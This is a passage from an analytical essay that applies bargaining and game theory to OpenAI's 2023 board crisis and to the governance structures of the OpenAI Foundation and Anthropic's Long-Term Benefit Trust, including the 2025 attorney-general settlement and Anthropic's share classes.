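Let H be the value to the board of holding firm if the staff stay, L the value of holding firm if they leave, and C the value of conceding. For an oversight body these values should reflect its purpose, which in OpenAI's case was the nonprofit's mission and not the company's profits. If the staff would leave with probability q, holding firm is worth (1 − q)H + qL on average. When L is below C and C is below H, this is more than C only if

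q < (H − C) / (H − L)

Suppose H is 100, C is 40 and L is 0. These numbers, like all those in the calculations below, are illustrative, since nobody has measured what the outcomes were worth to OpenAI's directors. The threshold is 60/100, or 0.6. If there is a 50% chance that the staff will leave, holding is worth 50, which is more than C, so the board should hold. If the chance is 70%, holding is worth only 30, so the board should concede.

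The same rule can be stated as a bet. By holding instead of conceding, the board gains 60 if the threat is a bluff and loses 40 if it is not. It can therefore hold at odds of up to 60 to 40 in favor of a departure.

The more harmful a demand is, the more risk a board should run to avoid granting it. If conceding were worth only 10, the threshold would be 0.9. If it were worth 80, the threshold would be 0.2, and the board should concede even though the threat is probably a bluff. Whatever the probability that the threat is real, a board that would rather lose its staff than concede should hold, and one that prefers conceding even to an easy victory has no reason to resist.

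### How a rival's offer makes departure likelier and worse

A company that offers jobs to the whole staff raises q by making leaving more attractive. The offer can also lower L, because the board may care where the staff go.

Without such an offer, employees who left OpenAI might have scattered among several companies and startups, so no competitor would have gained the whole team. The nonprofit could have tried to rebuild around the models it still controlled. A board that worries mainly about advanced AI being controlled by a company it cannot restrain might value this outcome at 50, compared with 40 for conceding. It should then hold firm even if it is certain that everyone will leave.

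If the staff would instead move together to a company outside the board's control, that company would gain most of what the board was supposed to oversee, and L might fall to 0. The board's threshold would then be 0.6, whereas before it would have held at any probability. Microsoft's offer came close to this case because Microsoft already had a license to OpenAI's technology.

Another director might see less difference between the two outcomes, since scattered researchers would also end up at companies without OpenAI's charter. If that director valued scattering at 20, the threshold would be 0.75, and the offer would lower it only to 0.6. Directors who agree on how likely the staff are to leave can still disagree about whether to hold, because they value the outcomes differently.

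### What the board should learn from the letter

As the earlier example of early and late signers showed, a letter that almost everyone signs is weak evidence of who would leave. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the revision. Suppose that 95% of staffs that would really leave would produce such a letter, and so would 70% of staffs that are bluffing. A board that had put the chance of a sincere threat at 0.3 should now put it at

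(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.37

This is well below 0.6, so the board should hold. If a rival's offer had already raised the chance to 0.6, the same letter would raise it to 0.67, and the board should yield.

The table gives the average value of holding firm in each case. Conceding is worth 40 throughout.

| Chance that the staff leave | Holding, if they would scatter | Holding, if they would move together |
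|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (no offer, no letter) | 85 | 70 |
| 0.37 (letter only) | 82 | 63 |
| 0.60 (offer only) | 70 | 40 |
| 0.67 (offer and letter) | 66 | 33 |

Holding is worse than conceding only in the bottom right-hand cell. With these numbers, the board gives in only if the offer has made departure both more likely and worse, and the letter has then reduced the board's remaining doubt.

The letter alone seldom changes the decision, because it does so only if the board had already put the chance of departure between about 0.53 and 0.6. A board that began at 0.3 would need evidence at least 3.5 times as likely to come from a sincere staff as from a bluffing one before it yielded. If 95% of sincere staffs would produce that evidence, at most 27% of bluffing staffs could produce it too. Several hundred signed employment contracts with a rival might be strong enough.

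The board would have learned much more if the staff had failed to produce a letter. Only 5% of sincere staffs would fail, against 30% of bluffing ones, so a board that began with a 0.6 probability that its staff were sincere should lower it to 0.2. Staff who are bluffing therefore need a letter with hundreds of names just to keep the board worried.

If the probability that staff would leave is 0.67, there is still a one in three chance that they would stay. The board knows this and yields anyway, so a bluff can succeed even when the directors make no mistake. It succeeds because the board can't distinguish employees who would stay from those who would leave. The OpenAI employee who afterwards called the letter "sort of a bluff" could therefore be right even if the directors' decision to yield was reasonable.

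### When both sides can wait

The threshold rule treats the standoff as a single decision, but each side can also hold out for another day, hoping the other will give in first. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, analyze one in which either side might be stubborn, meaning it always makes the same demand and never accepts less. A flexible bargainer can then gain by pretending to be stubborn. The derivation below follows the simplified version in Levin's (2006) lecture notes of the same title.

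A board and its staff are dividing something worth 1, and each demands 0.6. A side that concedes gets the remaining 0.4. In a dispute over a chief executive, the 0.4 might represent what the loser still gets, such as an investigation or a say in choosing new directors. Each side has a 10% chance of being stubborn, and the other side cannot tell whether it is.

Delay makes an agreement less valuable to both sides, but the board loses more. The board's daily impatience is 0.5, so an agreement tomorrow is worth about 61% as much to it as the same agreement today. The staff's is 0.1, so an agreement tomorrow is worth about 90% as much to them. The board might be in more of a hurry because customers and researchers could leave during the dispute, whereas the staff still receive their salaries and have another employer ready to hire them.

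In equilibrium, a flexible side that is still holding out must be indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer. The board could have 0.4 now, so with an impatience of 0.5 per day it loses 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, per day by waiting. If the staff concede, the board gets 0.6 instead of 0.4, a gain of 0.2. The board is therefore indifferent if the staff concede at a rate of 1 per day. The staff's impatience is only 0.1 per day, so they lose 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04, per day by waiting and are indifferent if the board concedes at a rate of 0.2 per day. Each side's rate of concession depends on the other side's impatience. In general, if side i demands a and side j demands b, i concedes at a rate equal to j's impatience times (1 − a)/(a + b − 1).

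A side looks more stubborn the longer it holds out, because only flexible bargainers concede. If it concedes at a rate of λ per day, the chance that it is still holding out after t days is e^(−λt). Once this chance has fallen to 0.1, every flexible bargainer has conceded and only stubborn ones remain. That takes 2.3 days for the staff and 11.5 days for the board.

But both sides must reach this point at the same moment. If the staff had proved themselves stubborn after 2.3 days while the board might still be flexible, a flexible board would concede immediately because it would gain nothing by waiting. Flexible staff would foresee this and refuse to concede just before the 2.3 days were up, so they would not have been conceding at a steady rate.

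It must therefore be certain after 2.3 days, instead of 11.5, that any board still holding out is stubborn. This is possible only if many flexible boards concede at the very start. The remaining boards concede at a rate of 0.2 per day, so 63% of them are still holding out after 2.3 days, and all of those must be stubborn. Stubborn boards make up 10% of all boards, so the boards that hold out at the start can be only 0.1/0.63, or 16%, of the total. The probability that a board concedes at the start is therefore 84%, or, in a single formula, 1 − 0.1^0.8 = 0.84. Among flexible boards alone, it is about 0.94.

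The staff thus gain a lot from being more patient, even though both sides make the same demand and are equally likely to be stubborn. Flexible staff can expect 0.57, while a flexible board can expect only 0.4. If both sides were equally impatient, their reputations would run out at the same time and neither would have to concede at the start. Each would then expect 0.4, no more than it would get by conceding immediately.

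OpenAI's staff may have been less patient than this example assumes, because they were waiting for a share sale that could have paid many of them more than $1 million. If their daily impatience were 0.4 instead of 0.1, the board would concede at once with a probability of only 0.37. A board's reputation can also make up for its impatience. If the staff had initially believed there was a 63% chance that the board was stubborn, the board would not have had to concede at the start.

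Making stubbornness rarer on both sides does not help the board. If each side had a 1% chance of being stubborn, the board would concede at once with a probability of 0.97. Abreu and Gul also consider bargainers who may be stubborn about many different demands. As the chance of stubbornness becomes negligible, delay disappears and the two sides receive shares inversely proportional to their impatience. With the rates used here, the staff would get five sixths and the board one sixth.

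Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in a laboratory game that included obstinate bargainers. Players imitated them, as Abreu and Gul predict, and some others opened with demands that accommodated them. But players made aggressive demands more often than the model predicts and held out longer before agreeing. A real board may therefore be less likely to give in at the start than the calculation implies, and both sides may lose more through delay.

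The researchers conclude that the model is most useful when some people have a well-established reason to be obstinate. A director who feels bound by a charter might have such a reason. In Abreu and Gul's basic model, the sides can only wait or concede, whereas OpenAI's staff could also leave for good. The model is better at explaining why a side in a hurry gives way than at predicting what happens after a rival makes a firm offer.

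### What the directors were weighing

The directors' goal in dismissing Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission", Toner told the Wall Street Journal in an interview that Fortune (2023) quotes. She said the dismissal was about trust, not AI safety. If so, H was the value of an OpenAI that kept its researchers and had a chief executive the directors could trust.

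C depended on how badly they thought of Altman. Extracts from McCauley's deposition, which Heath published, are more specific than the announcement of November 2023. She agreed that each of these incidents had contributed to the decision:

- Altman delayed the appointment of an AI safety expert to the board.
- He told the directors that an internal safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, the company's leading model.
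- He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without that board's review.
- He did not tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release.
- He claimed that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He claimed that the legal department had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need safety review.

A lawyer suggested the incidents and McCauley confirmed them, so the list may not reflect which ones mattered most to her. Four of the six concern the safety process or safety expertise, which seems to conflict with Toner's statement that the dismissal was not about safety. Both can be true if the directors' concern was that they could not trust what Altman told them about safety. Either way, conceding meant handing the company back to someone whose reports they did not believe.

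McCauley also doubted that Bret Taylor, who was to lead the new board, could make impartial decisions about Altman, because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director. The choice of successors must have made further concessions less worthwhile to her.

The directors disagreed most visibly about L, the value of holding firm if the staff left. In his deposition in October 2025, Sutskever identified Toner as the director who had told executives that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission, and he recalled that she put it even more directly. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at that time his own answer was "definitely 'No'".

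If Toner meant that losing the company was better than taking Altman back, then she valued L above C and should have held firm whatever the staff did. She may have meant only that the mission did not always require the company to survive. The remark could also have helped the board bargain, since a board that seems willing to let the company die looks stubborn in Abreu and Gul's sense. Staff could not easily tell these meanings apart, and many would have seen the remark as a reason to leave.

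Microsoft's offer made the argument harder to sustain. Destroying the company might serve a cautious mission if its work then stopped or slowed, but would do much less if the same people continued it at Microsoft, beyond the board's control. Toner later testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us", which is consistent with her estimate of L having fallen.

Sutskever thought that L was very low and that departure was close to certain. He testified at the trial about his change of sides: "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed" (CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*). He evidently believed that switching could help prevent the collapse.

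His change of mind also followed new information. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not at first know of Microsoft's plan to hire the staff. *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026) places his reversal after Microsoft's offer and the staff's threat. This sequence resembles the bottom right-hand cell of the table, although he learned within a day or two what others had watched develop since the Friday.

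He may have had a less flattering motive, which was to protect his shares, but he said in his deposition that on the Saturday he was not worried about losing them. He had an obvious reason to say this, though he had already put the shares at risk by voting to dismiss Altman.

### The proposed merger with Anthropic

That same weekend, the board discussed an alternative that could have raised L. Sutskever testified that Anthropic's leaders held a call with OpenAI's directors about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership. He placed the proposal on the Saturday or Sunday. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Anthropic initially expressed "excitement". Sutskever recalled that Anthropic also raised practical obstacles and that the talks ended very quickly.

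A merger would have given the board some protection against a walkout. Even if most of OpenAI's staff had left, its models would have passed to researchers who shared many of the directors' concerns about safety. If the directors valued that outcome at 50, they could have refused to take Altman back however likely staff were to leave. But the prospect of working for a competitor's managers might have driven out employees who would otherwise have stayed.

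The merger was never reliable insurance. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* suggests that the companies' complicated agreements with investors were the likely obstacle. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft in effect gave Microsoft a veto over any merger, so the directors would have needed permission from the company offering to hire their staff. The idea appears to have been dead by the Monday, when employees published their letter.

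Witnesses disagree about how much the directors wanted a merger. Sutskever said that he was very unhappy about the proposal, that the others were "a lot more supportive", and that Toner seemed the most supportive. Toner replied publicly that she had not brought about the call and that the other directors had not supported a merger, as Sutskever recalled. Her reply implies that a call took place. Sutskever admitted during the deposition that he did not know which side approached the other first, and he was recalling other people's attitudes almost two years later. His evidence that the board explored a merger is therefore much stronger than his evidence that most directors favored one.

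### Did the board misjudge, have no good move or yield too early?

Sutskever's testimony is the strongest evidence that the directors misjudged the staff. He said in his deposition that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. At the trial he criticized the board for rushing, for lacking experience and for accepting "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He had written the main memo and voted in the process himself, which makes the admission more believable, though he put much of the blame on his colleagues.

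Underestimating the chance of a mass departure to a single rival would mainly have affected the decision to dismiss Altman. Suppose leaving him in place was worth 50 to the directors. If they put the chance of a mass departure at 30%, dismissing him and holding firm was worth 70. If the chance was really 67%, the dismissal would end in a concession worth 40, less than leaving him in place. Conceding on the Tuesday could then have been right even though the board should not have dismissed him.

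The directors' defenders can answer that the board had no good option. To estimate how many people would leave with Altman, the directors would have had to ask senior staff, and someone might have warned him. Sutskever sent his memo only to the independent directors because he feared that Altman would learn of the discussions about removing him and "find a way to make them disappear". The board needed secrecy to dismiss Altman, so it could not find out beforehand how staff would react.

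Waiting was also risky. In the extracts Heath published, Toner testified that in April 2023 Altman had proposed removing D'Angelo from the board over a conflict of interest that did not meet the directors' agreed test. The board was also deadlocked over adding a safety expert. Sutskever said he had been waiting until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. That majority might not have lasted. If the directors valued leaving Altman in place at only 30, dismissing him would have been better even if it was certain to end in a concession worth 40.

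But this defense implies that directors who thought Altman's return would be a disaster should have accepted a very high risk of losing the staff. If they valued conceding at 10, they should have held firm unless the chance of the staff leaving was above 0.9. Since they gave in, they must have thought a walkout almost certain, found the final terms better than a disaster, or cared about something else. The terms did leave D'Angelo on the board and kept Altman off it at first.

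The argument that the board yielded too early depends on whether it could have waited for better evidence. Suppose there was a 67% chance that the staff would move together, and that waiting one more day would lower the board's payoff by 5 but show whether they were really leaving. If the board could still concede after that day and get them back, it would get 100 if the threat was a bluff and 40 if it was real. That averages about 60, or 55 after subtracting the 5 for waiting, which is better than the 40 from conceding immediately.

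Waiting stops being worthwhile if there is more than a 55% chance that staff who meant their threat would be gone for good by then. Microsoft had apparently signed no contracts yet, so a day's delay may well have been reversible. But the directors could not know that when they saw a public offer from one of the world's richest companies and a list of names covering most of their workforce. The first departures can also set off a rush that no later concession would stop.

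The evidence most strongly suggests that the board misjudged the situation on the Friday and that its concession on the Tuesday was defensible. It is much harder to say whether another day or two would have exposed the bluff, because that depends on how quickly several hundred people could have changed employers. The directors' view of Altman's conduct does not settle the matter, because they could have been right about him and still have been unable to remove him without unacceptable damage.

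### What the calculation leaves out

A single threshold for the whole board leaves out differences in the directors' values and information. Two of the three directors who still backed the dismissal could have agreed on the probability of a walkout and voted differently if one had valued that outcome at 50 and the other at 0. Toner has described how Microsoft's offer affected the board's thinking, but outsiders know less about what persuaded McCauley and D'Angelo, or whether one of them changed position first.

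Personal harm to directors can also lower the threshold, even if nothing changes for the mission. Toner said a lawyer for OpenAI tried to pressure her into reversing her decision, Fortune reported, and some investors were considering a lawsuit. If lawsuits and public anger lowered the directors' payoff from holding firm by 20, whether or not the staff left, H would fall to 80 and L to −20, and the threshold would drop from 0.6 to 0.4. A director who wanted to serve only the mission would have to leave this harm out of the calculation, which is difficult for an unpaid or part-time director without their own legal protection.

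The board can influence the probability that staff will leave. If the threshold is 60% and the chance of a walkout is 67%, directors need to lower that chance by just over seven points to make holding the better choice. A specific account of Altman's conduct might have done so. The board may have raised the probability when it named a new chief executive, Emmett Shear, whom few employees knew. Murati called Shear "rando twitch guy" in texts to Altman that The Verge (2026) quotes.

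The directors' private signals mattered for the same reason. In those texts, Murati told Altman that the board was convinced he had to go, and he asked why it had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". If his account was accurate, the board had shown some flexibility before it announced on the Sunday that it stood by its decision. Levin points out that in a war of attrition, a side that reveals it is not stubborn has more or less admitted defeat, because the other side then has every reason to wait. But the directors may only have been exploring terms, and Altman had reason to describe any such conversation as an invitation.

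A real walkout could also be partial. If only a third of the staff had left, the company might have survived in a weaker state, worth perhaps 60 to the board. This is better than the 40 from conceding, so the board should not count a partial departure as a defeat. But losing the 30 people who knew how to train the largest models might have done more harm than losing 300 others, and the directors could not have told which loss they faced by counting signatures.

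The calculation also omits later disputes. Staff and investors who see a board give in may expect it to give in again. If that expectation lowers the value of conceding from 40 to 25, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.75, and a board facing a 67% chance of departure should hold. Directors who resign as part of the settlement may give this too little weight, because the next threat will fall to their successors, who will have the same formal control over a staff that has learned how to defeat it.

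## What allows an oversight body to refuse

OpenAI's directors could have refused the staff's demand in November 2023, but because they could also grant it, everyone who wanted Altman back had a reason to keep pressing. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that negotiators can gain by giving up the freedom to concede, because the other side then has nothing to win by pressing them. Game theorists call this a commitment, a step that removes or penalizes one's own later choice to give in.

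### What a commitment can and cannot do

In the earlier example of a board and its staff, the board gets 6 from granting a demand, 10 from refusing if the staff stay, and 0 from refusing if they leave. Bluffing staff can win by committing themselves with a public vow to leave. If the board first commits itself to refusing, and the staff know this, they get 5 by staying quietly and 2 by taking the vow and leaving. They therefore stay quietly, and the board gets 10.

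Whichever side commits first and makes its commitment known has the advantage. If the board and the staff each commit before learning that the other has done so, the staff leave with a payoff of 2 and the board gets 0.

A commitment to refuse also doesn't stop staff from leaving if they have a good enough alternative. If their outside option is worth 7, a board that has bound itself loses them and gets 0, whereas a board that hasn't would grant the demand and get 6. If the chance of facing such staff is p, binding is worth 10(1 − p), which is more than 6 only when p is below 0.4. A bound board also can't correct its own mistake, which is a serious loss if the directors acted on incomplete information.

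A board can seldom bind itself completely, because the majority that passes a resolution can repeal it the next day. Most useful preparations leave the board free to concede but make refusing the better choice. In the later example, refusing was worth 100 if the staff stayed and 0 if they moved together to a rival, while conceding was worth 40. With a 67% chance of departure, refusing was worth only 33. Refusing would become the better choice if the chance of departure fell below 60%, if refusing and losing the staff were worth more than about 10 instead of 0, or if conceding were worth less than 33.

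| Preparation | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A successor who has agreed to serve | Staff are less likely to leave, and the company can run without those who do | More people know the secret, and the successor can demand generous terms |
| Evidence ready to publish | Staff and investors think better of the decision | Lawsuits, and exposure of the people who complained |
| Staff and investors briefed | Employees expect fewer colleagues to leave | A leak, if the briefing comes too early |
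| Reserves of money and computing | The company survives a walkout or a funding cut, and the board can wait | Money and machines stand idle while competitors use theirs |
| Contract terms on hiring and intellectual property | A partner's job offer is worth less, and technology does not follow the staff | Investors pay less for their stake |
| A public authority behind the board | The board cannot concede alone, or cannot do so quickly | Delay, and exposure to politics |

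### What the 2023 board had prepared

The directors' replacements for Altman were successors in name only, since Murati soon signed the letter against the directors and Shear reportedly threatened to resign. A successor strengthens a board only if they would rather serve than see their predecessor return, and the directors could not easily ask Murati which she preferred without revealing their plan. They could have promised a successor a large payment if they reinstated Altman, which would have made giving in more expensive but also given the successor a reason to hope they did.

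The directors also had evidence, but not in a form they could publish. Sutskever had written a long memo, and McCauley later confirmed six specific incidents. To use such material within hours, a board needs a short account that its lawyers have already cleared and that doesn't identify the people who complained. Since the board in the example only has to lower the chance of departure by about seven percentage points, even an account that persuaded a minority of the staff might have been enough.

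Nobody had briefed the staff in advance, and Microsoft heard only minutes before Altman did. The directors had a good reason to keep quiet until the dismissal, but much less reason afterwards. Sutskever answered employees' questions at a company-wide meeting that afternoon. A meeting like this can do more than separate conversations, because employees deciding whether to follow one another can see that their colleagues have heard the same explanation. But it helps the board only if the explanation persuades the employees.

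The board was weakest in money and computing. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Weiss (2026) shows how a lack of money can defeat even a perfectly sincere overseer. In his example, someone who cares only about the good of society controls a startup that has run out of cash. A safety feature would raise the product's net value to society by 10, but the investor threatens to withhold all funding unless the startup releases the product immediately.

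| Product's value to society without the feature | With the feature | What the overseer does under pressure | Loss to society from the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Closes the company, as it would have anyway | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Closes the company instead of releasing a safe product | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Releases the product without the feature | 10 |

In the last row the overseer gives in because a flawed but useful product is better than none. If the overseer had enough money to finish the feature, it wouldn't face that choice. Weiss assumes that the investor would carry out the threat to close the company, but the threat might be a bluff. The feature makes the product only somewhat less profitable, so an investor who expected to earn 8 without it and 6 with it would lose 6 by closing the company. An overseer with reserves can refuse without knowing whether the investor is bluffing,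 but OpenAI's directors depended on Microsoft for the computers that trained and ran their models.

The contract with Microsoft did little to help them. Nobody is known to have claimed that it barred Microsoft from hiring OpenAI's staff, and Microsoft already had a license to the technology. A different contract might have suspended the license to new models if Microsoft hired, for example, more than 20 employees within a year. In the coordination game described earlier, such a clause might have lowered the value of leaving from 4 back to 2, and so raised the tipping share from 20% of colleagues to 60%. Microsoft would have wanted something in return. The law also limits such terms. California voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and antitrust law restricts agreements between employers not to hire each other's staff.

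The attorneys general of Delaware and California already supervised the nonprofit in 2023, but the directors did not need their approval to reinstate Altman. If the directors had had to give the two offices three weeks' notice, they could have truthfully told the staff that they could not reinstate him that week. Some employees would probably have left in the meantime, and the board would have learned how many were serious about their threat to quit.

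### The attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

Two years later these officials did refuse to let OpenAI free its business from the nonprofit's control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she aimed to put the safety mission ahead of profit, keep the nonprofit in control, and get it a fair share of the business and access to its technology. She hired an outside law firm and the financial adviser Moelis & Company, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

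Outside groups urged them to go further. In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations asked Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, and AI researchers and legal scholars, including three Nobel laureates, asked both officials to stop the restructuring. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told Bonta that the coalition's petition contained "serious misconceptions". But OpenAI had already conceded the main point earlier in May, when it announced after talks with civic leaders and the two offices that the nonprofit would keep control.

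The published agreements record no threat by OpenAI, but it had leverage even without one, because it stood to lose $20 billion of SoftBank's planned investment if it did not restructure in time, and because it could leave California. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) opens by noting that OpenAI generates thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars of economic impact in the state each year. It also requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to moving either headquarters out of California, so Attorney General Bonta's office evidently thought a move was possible.

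Jennings and Bonta were in a much better position than the 2023 board. OpenAI wanted to make a change, so if the officials did nothing, the nonprofit stayed in control. The officials owned no shares and employed none of the researchers. Each passing month brought OpenAI closer to SoftBank's deadline, so unlike in 2023, delay hurt the company rather than its overseer, and the side in more of a hurry tends to give way. But the officials also had a reason to settle, since voters might have blamed them for driving away an employer or wrecking a charity worth tens of billions of dollars.

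The October 2025 settlement let OpenAI remove the cap on investors' returns and turn its business into a public benefit corporation. In return, OpenAI accepted these terms, among others:

- The nonprofit appoints all the company's directors and can remove them.
- The directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters.
- The nonprofit's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model even if it is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
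- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors get.
- California can hire experts, at the nonprofit's expense, to review major changes such as a transfer of control.

These are large concessions for a company that had planned to leave the nonprofit with a minority stake and no control. But the officials accepted a right to be notified when they might have asked for a veto. The agreement also lets the nonprofit's directors give up the special shares that give them their power to appoint. They could be pressured to do so, and 21 days is a short time for a state office to examine the case and go to court.

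The agreement may not last, because California and OpenAI can end it if both consent in writing. Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the terms. The outcome would then depend on who held those offices and how much they cared.

### Could OpenAI's foundation board hold out now?

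The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, is better prepared than its predecessor in some ways. Toner found out about ChatGPT from Twitter, whereas Kolter has a right to see the company's board papers. Fried and Reiter also quote a clause in the new company's charter under which directors have no personal "liability whatsoever" for putting the mission first on safety and security. This should reduce the fear of lawsuits, which can make a director yield too early. But the clause might not have covered the 2023 dismissal, because Toner described that decision as a matter of trust, not safety.

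The foundation's power to halt a release may be more useful than its power to dismiss a chief executive. A board that dismisses someone has to defend the new arrangement against people who want the old one back, while a committee that withholds approval can wait for others to meet its conditions. Staff could still threaten to leave over a blocked release, but they would be less likely to agree on a single demand than when they wanted a popular leader back.

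The foundation's finances are a weaker point. It owns 26% of the company and a warrant for more shares if the company's value rises far enough. Unlike a cash reserve, most of its wealth would fall with the share price if it refused something profitable. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may hesitate to refuse because a richer foundation gives them more money to spend on causes they favor.

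OpenAI has reduced its dependence on Microsoft but not ended it. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing but keeps rights to the confidential methods behind OpenAI's models until 2030 or until someone verifies that OpenAI has reached artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. A team that left for Microsoft could therefore still find much of its work there. The foundation would be little better able than the 2023 board to stop a rival from gaining both the staff and the technology.

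Most of the foundation's directors are among the people they are supposed to oversee. As of April 2026, all eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except Kolter. The Delaware agreement required at least two directors to serve only on the foundation's board by the end of October 2026, but two of eight could not outvote colleagues who had already approved a decision on the company's board.

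In November 2023, the nonprofit's board tried to impose its values on the business and failed. A critic named Weissman overlooked this attempt when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory" because nothing showed that the nonprofit had ever imposed them. The failed attempt supports his doubts better than inaction would, since directors might do nothing only because they see nothing to object to.

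### Anthropic's trust before and after the filing

Anthropic gave its power of refusal to an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and can balance the public's interests with those of stockholders. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors. They elect a majority of the company's directors and can remove the ones they elect, but they do not run the company.

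The trust's designers deliberately allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change it without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's own lawyers, calls this a safeguard for stockholders. The required majority grows over time, as the technology becomes more powerful and the need for commitment increases, but Anthropic has not published the figure. Fried and Reiter call the arrangement a "kill switch" and presume that investors could use it to dismiss the trustees.

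The trust's strength is hard to judge because the share of votes needed to override it is secret. The trustees could safely annoy most investors if overriding them took 90% of the votes, but not if it took 60%. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that Anthropic has never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Secrecy also weakens any commitment the trust might make, because investors who don't know they lack the votes may keep pressing.

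Ordinary vacancies can also weaken an oversight body. According to the blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the company's board had seven seats in early October 2026, and the trust had filled only three of its four. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so he would have decided any vote that split the three trust-elected directors from the other three.

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) keeps the trust's right to elect a majority of directors and divides the stock into five classes. The table also draws on Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

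| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
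| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | None |

The founders' single Class F share also elects the directors whom the trust does not choose. New stock cannot dilute it, and it lapses only when fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Lichtenberg reports that another holding, of 846.8 million shares, is about 5% of Anthropic. At that ratio, the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company, but they control just over half of most votes. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they would keep the vote if they did. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share follows the public's vote, which would give outside investors a power they otherwise lack.

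Public investors can no longer do much to the trust by themselves because, according to the filing, they generally cannot affect the outcome of any stockholder vote. The founders and employees together now appear able to overrule the trust, based on the blogger Mowshowitz's (2026) reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees vote only on limited matters, presumably including this one.

If he is right, the trust has gained protection against investors but not against an alliance of the chief executive and staff, which won at OpenAI in 2023. At Anthropic, that alliance could prevail legally without threatening a walkout, which could spare the company a week of crisis like OpenAI's. But trustees who objected to something the founders and staff both wanted, such as a profitable release, could expect to lose a vote. Employees who own a lot of stock have a financial reason to side with the founders,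 although some of OpenAI's staff have campaigned for stricter laws.

Anthropic has a far larger reserve than OpenAI had in 2023. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand, out of $141 billion raised, so the company could turn down an investor's ultimatum. But it has also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing, which a long halt in sales would soon make hard to pay for. The money belongs to the company, not to the trustees, who receive only a modest sum for their expenses, as Fried and Reiter understand it. Even if Amazon and Google have no votes, they can put pressure on Anthropic as suppliers of its computing.

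No public authority oversees the trust as the attorneys general oversee OpenAI's foundation, because the trust is not a charity. According to its lawyers, stockholders who have held enough of the company's equity for long enough can sue to enforce the trust's terms. The public has no comparable way to hold the trustees to their duties.

The current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Their reputations do not depend on Anthropic, and they could probably draw wide attention by resigning in protest. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. His view may understate the value of independence, but trustees who cannot judge technical claims will have to rely on the people they oversee.

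### Too little power or too much?

Weiss doubts that bodies like these can do what their designers hope. He argues that outsiders with a public mission often lack leverage even when they hold formal control, because the company cannot survive without its investors' money, its partners' computers or its founder's talent. He would judge a developer by which of these people it needs most. On this view, the attorneys general may have spent a year defending a form of control that matters less than it appears.

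Fried and Reiter accept that such guardians may do too little, but warn that they may also do too much, harming investors and defeating the guardians' own mission. They call this "double trouble".

The main case is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to an 11-member board on which nine directors chose their own successors. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the brand's integrity, while Unilever controlled money and operations and appointed the chief executive. The two sides kept their quarrels private for two decades. In 2008, by the board's account, its objections persuaded Unilever to keep a Vermont factory open.

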